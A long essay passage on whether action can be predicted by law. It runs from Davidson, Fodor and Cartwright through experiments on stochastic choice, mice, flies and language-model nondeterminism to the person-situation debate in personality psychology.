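Davidson thought that rough generalisations about action had some value, and he asked how one could improve them. He called a generalisation *homonomic* if scientists can make it more exact by adding conditions in the vocabulary it already uses. He called it *heteronomic* if it gives us good reason to think that a strict law is at work, but we would have to switch to a different vocabulary to state that law. "Windows break when cricket balls hit them" is heteronomic, since an exact version would not mention windows or cricket.

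Davidson thought that generalisations about action are heteronomic because the mind is not a closed system. A blow to the head or a bad night's sleep can change what someone does, but neither is one of the person's beliefs or desires. Much useful science is heteronomic for similar reasons, as he acknowledged, so this alone does not distinguish psychology from other sciences.

Decision theory looks like a counterexample, because it sharpens claims about action while still talking about beliefs and wants. Suppose the liar values keeping the money at 10, being caught in a lie at −20 and confessing at 0. If he thinks the probability of being caught is *p*, the expected value of lying is

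```
10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p
```

He should lie if *p* is below one third and confess if it is above. That is much more precise than "he lies to keep the money". But we get the numbers from his earlier choices and remarks, which we interpret by assuming he is fairly consistent. His sister also can't tell from the calculation whether the numbers will be the same on Friday, after he has gone two nights without sleep. A sleep researcher might be able to tell her, though probably not in terms of beliefs and wants.

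### Do wishes do any work?

The main objection to anomalous monism is that it makes mental properties causally irrelevant. Ted Honderich illustrated this with two green French pears on a scale. They push the pointer to the two-pound mark because of their weight, and their colour and origin make no difference. Similarly, if all strict laws are physical, the liar's wish seems to move his lips because of its physical properties. The fact that it is a wish *to keep the money* seems as irrelevant as the colour of the pears.

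Davidson answered in 1993 that one event causes another however we describe them, and that it is a mistake to ask which description makes it a cause. He added that mental properties depend on physical ones, so two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. If the liar had not wanted the money, something physical in him would have been different, and he might have told the truth. Jaegwon Kim and others replied that the physical difference would then do all the causing. Their objection was about properties, and Davidson mostly refused to discuss causes in those terms, so it is easy to see why they were unconvinced.

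### Other things being equal

Jerry Fodor thought that Davidson's standard for laws was too high. Sciences other than basic physics rely on *ceteris paribus generalisations*, which hold "other things being equal" and have exceptions that nobody has fully listed. One of Fodor's examples was that a meandering river erodes its outer bank, which won't happen if the river freezes or somebody lines the bank with concrete. Geologists can't list every such exception in geological terms, but they don't conclude that geology has no laws. Fodor thought psychology should be treated the same way.

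The corresponding generalisation about action is "if someone wants Y and believes X brings it about, they do X". Taken literally, this is false, because people sometimes want other things more, know of an easier way, forget, or lose their nerve. In *The Logic of Intending and Predicting*, Botting (2017) quotes Alvin Goldman's admission that nobody knows a precise law connecting wants and beliefs with acts. Goldman still thought we could know that wants and beliefs cause acts.

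One way to save the generalisation is to make it true by definition. If the liar confesses, we may say that he can't really have wanted to keep the money. Botting describes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's comparison with magnets. When a sample resembles a magnet in every other way but doesn't attract iron, physicists keep the law that magnets attract iron and say the sample isn't a magnet. But there are other ways to identify a magnet, and other signs of a want, such as what people say and the look on their faces. If the confession is the only evidence that the liar no longer wanted the money, nobody could have used the generalisation to predict the confession.

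Adding "other things being equal" raises a similar objection. Stephen Schiffer argued in 1991 that a generalisation with this clause states nothing definite, because nobody can say which other things have to be equal. John Earman and John Roberts argued in 1999 that such generalisations can't be tested. If the liar tells the truth, a defender of "he lies, other things being equal" can say that other things were not equal, so the claim seems compatible with anything he does.

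Fodor replied that there is a fact about which conditions are missing, even if psychologists can't state it. On his account, wanting and believing take some physical form in each person. The generalisation holds if each such form has a *completer*, a further condition that guarantees the act when combined with that form, though neither guarantees it alone. (He allowed a form to lack a completer for this generalisation if it has completers for many other laws about the same states.) But completers are too easy to find. Some odd condition of the brain would presumably make a person who wants Y, and believes X brings it about, carefully avoid X. By Fodor's test, "they avoid X, other things being equal" would then also be a law.

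Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a better test in 1995. Whenever the generalisation fails, some independent factor must explain the failure, and a factor is independent only if it also explains something else. Suppose the liar still wants the money on Friday, still expects his sister to believe him, and confesses anyway. Guilt counts as an independent factor if it also explains why he slept badly on Wednesday and sent his sister flowers on Thursday, but not if the confession is the only evidence of it.

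This test answers the charge that the "other things being equal" clause can excuse any exception. But Earman and Roberts found that "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes the test, though it is clearly not a law. When a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and explains much else about it. Its shape has nothing to do with whether it conducts. So the test can rule out bad excuses without showing that the "if" part of a generalisation makes any difference to the "then" part.

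A forecaster could also object that Pietroski and Rey's test is used to assess explanations of exceptions after the event. The liar's sister may agree on Saturday that guilt explains the confession, but to predict it on Thursday she needed to know how much guilt would be enough. Earman and Roberts thought that sciences such as psychology should instead make statistical claims about well-defined populations. One such claim would be that, in a particular population, people who want Y and believe that doing X will bring it about do X more often than people who don't. This is weaker than a law, but a psychologist can test it.

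### Two seconds of falling

Galileo's law of falling bodies also has exceptions. According to the law, an object that starts from rest falls a distance *d* = ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. After 2 seconds the distance is ½ × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. A feather dropped from a window falls a much shorter distance in that time.

Physicists can say why. Air resists a moving object with a force, called drag, of about ½*ρCAv*², where *ρ* is the density of the air, *A* is the area the object presents to it, *v* is the object's speed and *C* is a number that depends mainly on its shape. As the object speeds up, drag grows until it balances the object's weight, and after that the object falls at a steady terminal speed *u*. If *C* and *A* stay constant, the distance it falls from rest is

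```
d = (u² / g) × ln(cosh(gt / u))
```

where ln is the natural logarithm and cosh the hyperbolic cosine. For three objects in ordinary air, the formula gives these distances after 2 seconds:

| Object | Terminal speed (metres per second) | Galileo's law | With drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel ball, 5 cm across | 95 | 19.6 m | 19.5 m |
| Table-tennis ball | 8.6 | 19.6 m | 12.1 m |
| Light feather | 1 | 19.6 m | 1.9 m |

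The correction for drag uses only the quantities mechanics already used: mass, length, time and quantities built from them. This makes the generalisation homonomic, in Davidson's terms. Physicists can also measure drag separately in a wind tunnel, and they can remove it. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the moon, where there is no air, and they landed together.

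The generalisation about wants and beliefs has no correction of this kind. We can name things that interfere with it, often in ordinary psychological terms such as guilt, tiredness and fear. But we have no way to measure the liar's guilt apart from its effects on what he says and does, and no formula for subtracting it from his greed.

Physicists may also know when they can stop adding conditions. Hempel contrasted two statistical predictions. In one, John Jones, who is taking penicillin for a streptococcal infection, will probably recover, but not if his streptococci are resistant to it. One new fact changes the prediction, as it did for the man at the bottom of the cold lake. In the other, 10 milligrams of radon, which has a half-life of 3.82 days, will almost certainly shrink to about 2.5 milligrams in 7.64 days. The theory of radioactive decay implies that temperature, pressure and the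 age of the sample make no difference. Physicists can't predict when a given atom will decay, but they know that they have left out no relevant condition. Like Jones's doctor, the liar's sister has no theory for judging when she has asked enough questions.

### Physics idealises too

It would be unfair, though, to compare ordinary conduct with the simplest cases in physics. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argued that even the basic laws of physics are false as descriptions of what happens. According to the law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. But two protons don't draw together, because the electrical repulsion between them is about 10³⁶ times stronger. We can add "if no other forces are acting", but then the law applies to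 hardly anything, since nearly everything is subject to more than one force.

Cartwright concluded that a law of this kind describes what a body has the *capacity* to do. Stoutland calls this a quasi-Aristotelian way of understanding laws. Physicists can predict what happens when they can shield a capacity from interference or calculate how several capacities combine, but often they can do neither. Cartwright borrowed Otto Neurath's example of a banknote that the wind carries across a square in Vienna. Nobody can predict where it will land, and she doubted that mechanics has a model of every influence on it.

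Earman and Roberts replied that the law of gravitation needs no "other things being equal" clause. It gives the gravitational force between two bodies, and it remains true when other forces are present. Whether the bodies come together depends on the total force, which physicists find by adding the separate forces as vectors. This is a good answer about gravitation, but it does little to help anyone predict where the banknote will land.

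Cartwright's argument therefore narrows the gap between physics and psychology. The banknote's path is about as hard to predict as the liar's behaviour, and a laboratory experiment on falling bodies succeeds partly because the experimenters pumped out the air. A gap remains because physicists have a rule for combining separately measured forces that works even for combinations nobody has tried, and psychologists have little that is comparable.

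### Over what range does it hold?

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward proposed comparing generalisations by whether they are *invariant*, without first deciding which ones are laws. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold when someone changed the things it mentions. The change has to be an *intervention*, which affects the outcome only through the thing it changes. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not cause a storm, so the link between needle and storm is not invariant under that change. Doubling a spring's stretch doubles its pull, so that link is invariant until the spring is stretched so far that it deforms or breaks.

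A generalisation can therefore be useful without being universal, provided that we know roughly where it stops holding. Galileo's law is fairly accurate for steel balls falling for a few seconds, but inaccurate for feathers. "Spherical bodies conduct electricity" fails completely, because turning a glass cube into a glass sphere doesn't make it conduct. Invariance supplies what Pietroski and Rey's test left out. On Woodward's view, wanting the money also helps to cause the liar's lies if he would stop lying when he stopped wanting it, whether or not a strict law mentions wants.

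The idea is easy to apply to the liar. His sister could show him that she has the bank statement, so that he no longer expects a lie to work. If he then tells the truth, she has some evidence that he lies because he expects to be believed. She could also find out whether he lies about £50 as well as £5,000, and to his brother as well as to her. She would learn a little more each time about where the generalisation holds, but not whether it holds beyond the cases she has tried.

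With people, however, we can rarely change one condition without changing others. A physicist can heat a gas without changing how much of it there is. When the sister shows the liar the bank statement, she changes what he believes about his chances, but she may also make him ashamed, or angry with her for checking. If he then confesses, any of these could be the cause. She can't undo the test and try a gentler one on the same man, because he will remember the statement the next time she asks. A forecast can also change the behaviour it predicts if the person hears it, as Alasdair MacIntyre and others have argued.

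## Does an agent do the same thing when the conditions repeat?

The liar's sister can't return her brother to Monday and ask him again. Experimenters have the same problem with people, though they can reduce it by asking about something dull, mixing the repeats in with other questions and giving no feedback. With laboratory animals, they can also match genes and upbringing. With a language model, they can restore the exact starting point as often as they like. If agents respond differently only because something has changed, their responses should vary less as experimenters match more of the conditions. This holds for language models, but only when engineers control a condition that most users don't know exists.

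### The same gamble twice

Economists have studied repeated choice mostly with gambles, because they can describe a gamble exactly and pay out real money. Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, repeatedly offered Harvard students and National Guardsmen the same bets at poker dice. The men accepted a bet more often as its prize grew, and for middling prizes the same man sometimes took the bet and sometimes refused it. A man with fixed tastes would have refused the bet until the prize reached some amount and accepted it at any higher prize.

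Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 80 people to choose between two gambles in each of 100 pairs, then asked them the same questions on another day. About a quarter of the answers changed, even though people could say they had no preference.

It is hard to know what to make of a quarter. If someone picks one of two gambles with probability *p* each time, and the two occasions are independent, the answers agree with probability

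```
p² + (1 − p)²
```

When *p* is 0.85, this comes to about 0.75. So 75 per cent agreement could mean that everyone had a favourite in every pair and chose it about 85 per cent of the time. It could also mean that people had a firm favourite in half the pairs and chose at random in the rest. In the first case, a forecaster would be fairly confident about every answer, while in the second she would be certain about half the answers and could only guess the others. Asking each question twice can't distinguish these possibilities, but asking it ten times could.

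### Mistakes, indifference and deliberate variety

People might change their answers because they make mistakes, because their tastes shift with their mood, because they don't care, or because they want to vary. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

In one part of an experiment, people chose between pairs of lotteries, and the same question came up three times, without warning and with others in between. As in earlier studies, nearly everyone (90 per cent) gave different answers to the same question at least once. In a later part, the experimenters told people beforehand that they would ask each question three times in a row. Still, 71 per cent varied their answers, even though moods rarely change in a few seconds and someone who has just worked out which lottery is better has no need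 to work it out again. Of those people, 79 per cent said in a questionnaire that they had done it on purpose, and they typically mentioned hedging or diversifying.

Hedging makes sense for an investor who will own everything in the portfolio, but the experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round, so there was no portfolio. Anyone who varied their answers was in effect letting chance decide between the lotteries. Standard decision theory gives no reason to do that. If lottery A is worth 10 to someone and B is worth 8, an even chance of getting either is worth 9, which is less than A.

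Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have a model in which it is reasonable to want to mix two options by choosing between them at random. In a simplified version, a woman is unsure how much she dislikes risk. If she dislikes it a little, A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 4. If she dislikes it a lot, A is worth 4 and B is worth 10. She is cautious, so she judges each option by its lower figure, and A and B both score 4. An even chance of A or B is worth 7 either way, so she prefers to mix.

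A person who is indifferent between two lotteries may answer at random, but she won't pay for a coin toss to decide. Yet when Agranov and Ortoleva offered a computerised coin toss for a small fee on some questions, 29 per cent of people bought it at least once. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2022) describes a further experiment in which people could choose between a fixed sum and a lottery with an even chance of $20 or nothing, or set the odds of getting the sum or the lottery. On average they wanted to mix for every fixed sum from about $5 to about $12. Indifference can't explain such a wide range, because someone who is indifferent between the lottery and $8 should clearly prefer $9 to the lottery.

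Mistakes also explain the results poorly. In a popular model of error, a person gathers noisy impressions of two options until the evidence for one passes a threshold. The closer the options are in value, the more often this process picks the worse one. In the 2015 experiment, people varied their answers almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, which seems to fit the model. But among those questions, how close the lotteries were in value hardly predicted who would vary.

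I would not rest too much on the questionnaire, since people are good at inventing reasons afterwards.

Telling people that a question will come up three times may hint that the experimenters want three answers, but some of the behaviour is harder to explain away. When Agranov and Ortoleva raised the stakes tenfold on one question, half of the people still varied their answers, about as many as before. The German university admissions system once asked real applicants for several rankings of universities and used one, picked at random, and 14 per cent submitted rankings that contradicted each other. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that tastes shift and people make mistakes, and they present the wish to randomise as an additional cause of the variation.

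The cause of the variation matters to a forecaster. If people vary by mistake, they should vary less when they have more time or clearer options. If their tastes shift, finding out what shifts them should help. Neither approach will help much with someone who varies on purpose, but her *rate* of variation may still be predictable. In an experiment by Agranov, Paul J. Healy and Kirby Nielsen, people faced the same choice 20 times in several quite different kinds of problem. Some mixed their answers in every kind of problem, while others gave the same answer all 20 times.

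### The same person six months later

Researchers also ask whether people keep their positions relative to one another when they repeat a whole test. The correlation between their first and second scores is the test's *retest reliability*. Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. These included questionnaires about attitudes to risk, questions about real habits such as smoking and gambling, and games in which people took risks for money. When 109 of the adults repeated the tests six months later, they kept their positions much better on the questionnaires and habit questions than on most of the games.

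So people's descriptions of their risk-taking predicted their later descriptions better than their play predicted their later play. This doesn't prove that self-descriptions are more accurate, since a man may call himself a daredevil for decades because he likes the description. But when he answers a questionnaire he is also summarising years of conduct, while a game records a few choices on one afternoon, and the gamble experiments show how much such choices vary.

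A low correlation between sessions can also come from people being too similar. Suppose everyone in a group takes between 48 and 52 risks out of 100, and each person's count changes by one or two between sessions. The counts from one session would closely predict those from the next, but people's ranking would change a lot.

### Matched mice and a fly in a white drum

Mice allow much closer matching. Breeders produce an inbred strain by mating brothers with sisters for many generations, until the animals are genetically almost identical. In *Genetics of mouse behavior*, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tested several inbred strains and one mutant at the same time in laboratories in Albany, Edmonton and Portland, using the same equipment and procedures. They also matched many other conditions, including the age of the mice.

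The strains differed markedly on all six tests, so genes had a large effect. But results also differed between laboratories, and on some tests the size of the difference between two strains depended on the laboratory. Preference for alcohol was much the same everywhere, but behaviour in a raised maze, a common test of anxiety, varied more. A scientist who tested a mutant in only one place could have mistaken a result specific to that laboratory for an effect of the gene.

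Crabbe and colleagues couldn't say what caused the differences. One possible cause was an experimenter in Edmonton who was allergic to mice and wore a respirator with a noisy motor. The results show that three careful teams could match every condition they thought of and still miss something that affected the mice. Because the conditions weren't identical, the results don't show that mice act differently under identical conditions.

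Maye and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, removed almost all changes in a fruit fly's surroundings. They fixed the fly to a device that measures its attempts to turn, and put it inside a plain white drum. The fly had nothing to look at or react to, but it kept trying to turn left and right.

The fly's turns came in clusters with long pauses between them. If they were simple noise, they would be spaced like the clicks of a Geiger counter, where the time since the last click doesn't help predict when the next will come. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain generates the variation by a process with its own structure. A fly's hidden state can therefore change while its surroundings stay the same.

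The experiment doesn't show whether a fly in the same complete state would do the same thing twice, because nobody can return a fly to an earlier state. Some deterministic processes look just as irregular as the fly's behaviour. The question would be much easier to answer for an agent that could be returned to an earlier state, which is nearly possible with a language model.

### How a language model picks a word

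A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the prompt asks whether the speaker took the money, and only two tokens are possible, "No" with a score of 2 and "Yes" with a score of 1. Then

```
P(No) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))
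```

where *e* is about 2.718 and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. The scores stay the same at every temperature, but the probabilities don't:

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "No" if the number is below 0.73 and "Yes" otherwise. This step is called *sampling*. The model computes its next scores from text that includes the chosen token, so one different token can change everything after it.

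Even this randomness is repeatable. The "random" numbers usually come from a calculation that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same series. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that two copies of a model will write the same text if they start with the same prompt and seed and compute exactly the same scores.

An operator can also generate replies without random numbers. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs simply pick the highest-scoring token each time. One would then expect the same prompt to always produce the same reply.

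### Why temperature zero isn't enough

In practice, an agent often doesn't do the same thing when the conditions repeat, and the explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

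The chips that run a language model have many parts working at once, but the calculations that produce a reply don't normally depend on which part finishes first. A chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, therefore rejects a common explanation for why replies vary. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions, and many engineers thought the replies varied because the order of those additions depended on which part of the chip finished first.

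The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server handles requests from several users together in a *batch*. The program divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, so the last digits of a score depend on how many other people sent a request at that moment. No information passes from one user's conversation to another's, but a user who sends the same prompt twice cannot tell that the batch has changed.

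Thinking Machines tested this by asking a large Alibaba model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City". When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

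This is about as near as anyone has come to repeating an agent's complete state, and the response repeated too. Running on a computer doesn't guarantee this, since the earlier 80 replies also came from a computer with the same model, prompt and settings. The method that made the replies repeatable was also slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

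A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, because the top token's score is well ahead of the next one. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the top token when a small model processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token differed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 4 per cent of steps where the two highest scores were almost tied. When the same text was run alone twice, nothing changed.

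They also found that with texts of 512 tokens, the batch made no difference to the gap between the top scores at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, it changed the gap at more than half of the steps for some batch sizes. Someone who tested only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable.

Near-ties matter most for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since one changed token early on can change the reasoning that follows. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the most likely word changed between set-ups. On one set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

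Yuan and colleagues gave four models the same tests at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from a mathematics competition, one small reasoning model's score had a standard deviation (roughly its typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points. If the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would also be about 9 points (0.5/√30). On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was only about 1 point.

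All these figures come from a number format that keeps two or three significant digits. When Yuan and colleagues used a format that keeps about seven, the variation on AIME disappeared, but this format needs about twice as much memory and time. Batches still matter when the temperature is above zero, because they change the probabilities from which the program samples. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that these probabilities shift noticeably for tokens that are neither almost certain nor almost impossible.

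### Agents that act

A language model becomes an *AI agent* when a program lets it take actions, such as searching the web or changing a file, and feeds the results back to it. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model reads the agent's state, which includes its instructions, its memory and the conversation so far, and then writes text. The program turns the text into an action, and the result becomes part of the state for the next round.

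In their example, a customer wants a refund and the agent has four possible first moves. It looks up the order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a human with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and refuses with probability 0.019. Two runs make the same first move with probability

```
0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019² ≈ 0.47
```

Even when one first step is clearly the most common, two runs start differently more than half the time. The agents are then in different situations, because one has an order record and the other may be waiting for a colleague.

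Real agents are often far more regular than this, but they also take many steps. Suppose that, as long as two runs have matched so far, they also match at the next step with probability 0.98. The chance that they match for all 50 steps of a task is

```
0.98^50 ≈ 0.36
```

With 200 steps, the chance of repeating them all is less than 2 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of repeating all 50 steps, an agent would have to repeat each step about 99.9 per cent of the time.

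Setting the temperature to zero helps less with an agent than with a single reply, because the environment the agent acts on also changes. The table, adapted from a longer list by Hydari and Iqbal, shows some of the points where two runs can diverge.

| Source of difference | What changes | How a tester can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which token the program picks | Reuse the seed |
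| The server | The last digits of the scores | Make the calculation independent of the batch |
| Memory | The text that the model reads | Restore a saved copy |
| Tools | What a search or database returns | Replay recorded results |

A tester who did all of this could in principle replay a run exactly. A replay can help the tester find out why an agent deleted a file, for example, but it is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do in a later run, when the web pages, the memory and the other users will all be different.

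Two runs can also take different routes and both succeed, so it is worth measuring outcomes separately. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents deal with simulated customers and repeated each task several times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, completed about 61 per cent of the tasks for an online shop on a single attempt. It completed just under 25 per cent of them on all eight of eight attempts. (The simulated customers were language models too, so some of the variation was theirs.)

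If the agent's chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, it would have completed only about 2 per cent of the tasks eight times in a row. It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others. The average doesn't show this difference, just as the 75 per cent agreement in Hey and Orme's experiment could have come from a mixture of firm preferences and random choices.

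### Steady rates and unsteady answers

A model's total score can be steady even when its individual answers vary. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.7, the small model Llama-3-8B got 52 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across the ten rounds. Yet it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 25 per cent of the questions. Someone who knew its score in the first round could predict its score in the second almost perfectly, but would still have little idea how it would answer many of the questions.

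On a test with many questions, the score stays steady because about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The AIME scores moved so much because, with only 30 questions, these changes cancel out much less.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared three small models' replies to school mathematics problems with and without a time-saving method that reuses earlier calculations. The method changed the text of 34 to 47 per cent of the replies, but average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Between 1 and 2 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong, and nearly as many or more went from wrong to right.

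Larger models may also be more consistent on single answers. Pinhanez and colleagues tested three models with roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama-3-8B. At the same temperature, these models answered consistently on more than 90 per cent of the questions. But one of the three, Mixtral, was consistent on 98 per cent of the questions and consistently wrong on 29 per cent.

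Repeating the same conditions can justify predicting a rate, such as "given this prompt, the model answers correctly about half the time", even when it can't justify predicting the next reply. The rate is specific to those conditions, and a different wording or task may produce a different rate. For many purposes a rate is enough, as when an insurer sets premiums without knowing which drivers will crash.

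Mostly consistent behaviour is not enough when a single response can do serious harm. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that people may tolerate occasional bad language from a model, but not even one reply that encourages somebody to commit suicide. If a model produces such a reply once in 1,000 conversations, a tester who repeats the prompt 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it.

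## Does a person's behaviour in one situation predict it in another?

A woman may know exactly how often her brother lies to her about money and still not know whether he cheats at cards. Most people would guess that he does, because we usually talk about honesty as if each person were equally honest in every situation. Psychologists test this guess by measuring *cross-situational consistency*, which is how far people keep their rank order on a behaviour from one kind of situation to another. If the guess is right, the children who cheat most in a spelling test should also steal most when nobody is looking.

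### Cheating children and talkative boys

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children could change their answers while marking their own tests, keep coins that came with a puzzle, or overstate their results in an athletic contest. Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child who cheated on one task was only slightly more likely than others to cheat on a different one. The correlation between two different tests averaged a little over 0.2, which means that the child who cheats more on one test, out of two picked at random, also cheats more on the other about 56 or 57 per cent of the time. They concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

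Theodore Newcomb published a similar result for sociability in 1929. He studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp and collected daily records of behaviour such as how much of the time a boy talked at table or played alone. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) reports that the average correlation across situations was about 0.14 and that the most common value was zero. Newcomb was so shocked that he gave up the study of personality and became a social psychologist.

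Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He also found that the correlation between personality questionnaire scores and behaviour rarely exceeded about 0.3. Newcomb had predicted behaviour from other behaviour rather than from questionnaires, but the results were about equally poor. Mischel (2009) later recalled repeatedly reading articles and dissertations in which investigators blamed their tests for failing to predict behaviour in particular situations, and none questioned the theory behind the tests. He encountered the same failure of prediction himself when he helped select the first Peace Corps volunteers.

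Many psychologists read the book as an attempt to abolish their field. For more than a decade they argued over whether the person or the situation accounts for more of what people do.

### Epstein's reply

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the critics had been wrong to correlate single acts. One act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour, much as one question is a poor test of arithmetic. Someone may be quiet at lunch because of a headache or a dull neighbour. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a textbook by the psychologist David Funder, explains that such effects tend to cancel out over many occasions, so a person's average behaviour is easier to predict than their behaviour at any one moment.

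The size of the effect follows from a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. In a simple example, each person's score on an occasion is the sum of a steady part and a part that changes every time. If the steady part has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1 across people and the changing part has a variance of 4, the correlation between two single occasions is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, about what Hartshorne and May found.

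Averaging 20 occasions leaves the steady part as it was but divides the variance of the changing part by 20, from 4 to 0.2. The correlation between two such averages is therefore 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. In general, if single occasions correlate at *r*, two averages of *n* occasions each correlate at

```
nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

(20 × 0.20) / (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 4 / 4.8 ≈ 0.83
```

The sister may care more about what her brother will do on Thursday than about his next 20 occasions. An average of *n* occasions correlates with the next single occasion at

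```
r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

(0.20 × √20) / √4.8 ≈ 0.41
```

This correlation is lower because the average has lost most of its changing part, while Thursday still has all of its own. The table gives both correlations for different amounts of observation, again with *r* at 0.20.

| Occasions in the average | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with the next single occasion |
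|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

However long the sister watches, the last column can't rise above √0.20, which is about 0.45.

Both sides could claim this result, and both had their arithmetic right, because the 0.83 and the 0.41 follow from the same 0.20. Epstein's side could point to the 0.83 as proof that people really do differ in honesty or sociability, and that Newcomb's 0.14 was compatible with large and lasting differences. Mischel's side could point to the 0.41, which means that even after 20 observations, a forecaster can account for only 17 per cent of the variation in what people do next.

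Funder thinks that when we call somebody friendly we usually mean how they will act over time, and that this is also what we need to know when choosing a roommate or an employee. He seems right about roommates. But a parole board may worry more about a single act than about the prisoner's average behaviour over the next ten years, and Epstein's reply, which concerns averages, is much less reassuring for that purpose.

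In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) had 42 people report on their feelings at randomly chosen moments, and collected 3,512 reports, or about 84 per person. People's single responses were seldom highly consistent across situations, but their averages tended to be both consistent and stable over time.

### An average of what?

The calculation treats everything except the steady part of a person's behaviour as noise, but some of that variation might be a regular response to a particular kind of situation. A boy could be consistently loud at lunch and silent in class, and averaging the two would make him seem moderately talkative.

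Half of the changing variance of 4 might recur whenever the person is in the same kind of situation, while the other half is noise. Two acts in different situations would still correlate at 0.20, so Newcomb would have noticed no difference. But two acts in the same kind of situation would share that recurring variance of 2, and so correlate at (1 + 2)/5, or 0.60. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the choice of which behaviour to observe could affect how accurately a forecaster could predict.

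| What the forecaster has observed | What she predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 occasions in 20 different situations | One act in a new situation | 0.41 |
| 20 lunchtimes | One act in a different situation | 0.25 |
| 20 lunchtimes | What happens at the next lunch | 0.76 |

So a long record doesn't help much with a new situation if all of it comes from one place. It also matters why somebody's average is stable. A man may be equally sociable in March and April because he is a sociable man, or because he spent both months in the same office with the same friends. If he takes a job at a lighthouse, his old average may become useless. (Habits, and changes in people over years, raise problems of their own.)

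Real people resemble this example if their behaviour varies between situations in the same way each time. To find out whether it does, researchers have to watch the same people many times in each of several kinds of situation.

### The summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright did this with 7- to 13-year-olds at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, especially aggression, and published the results in 1994. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded what happened to the child and how the child reacted.

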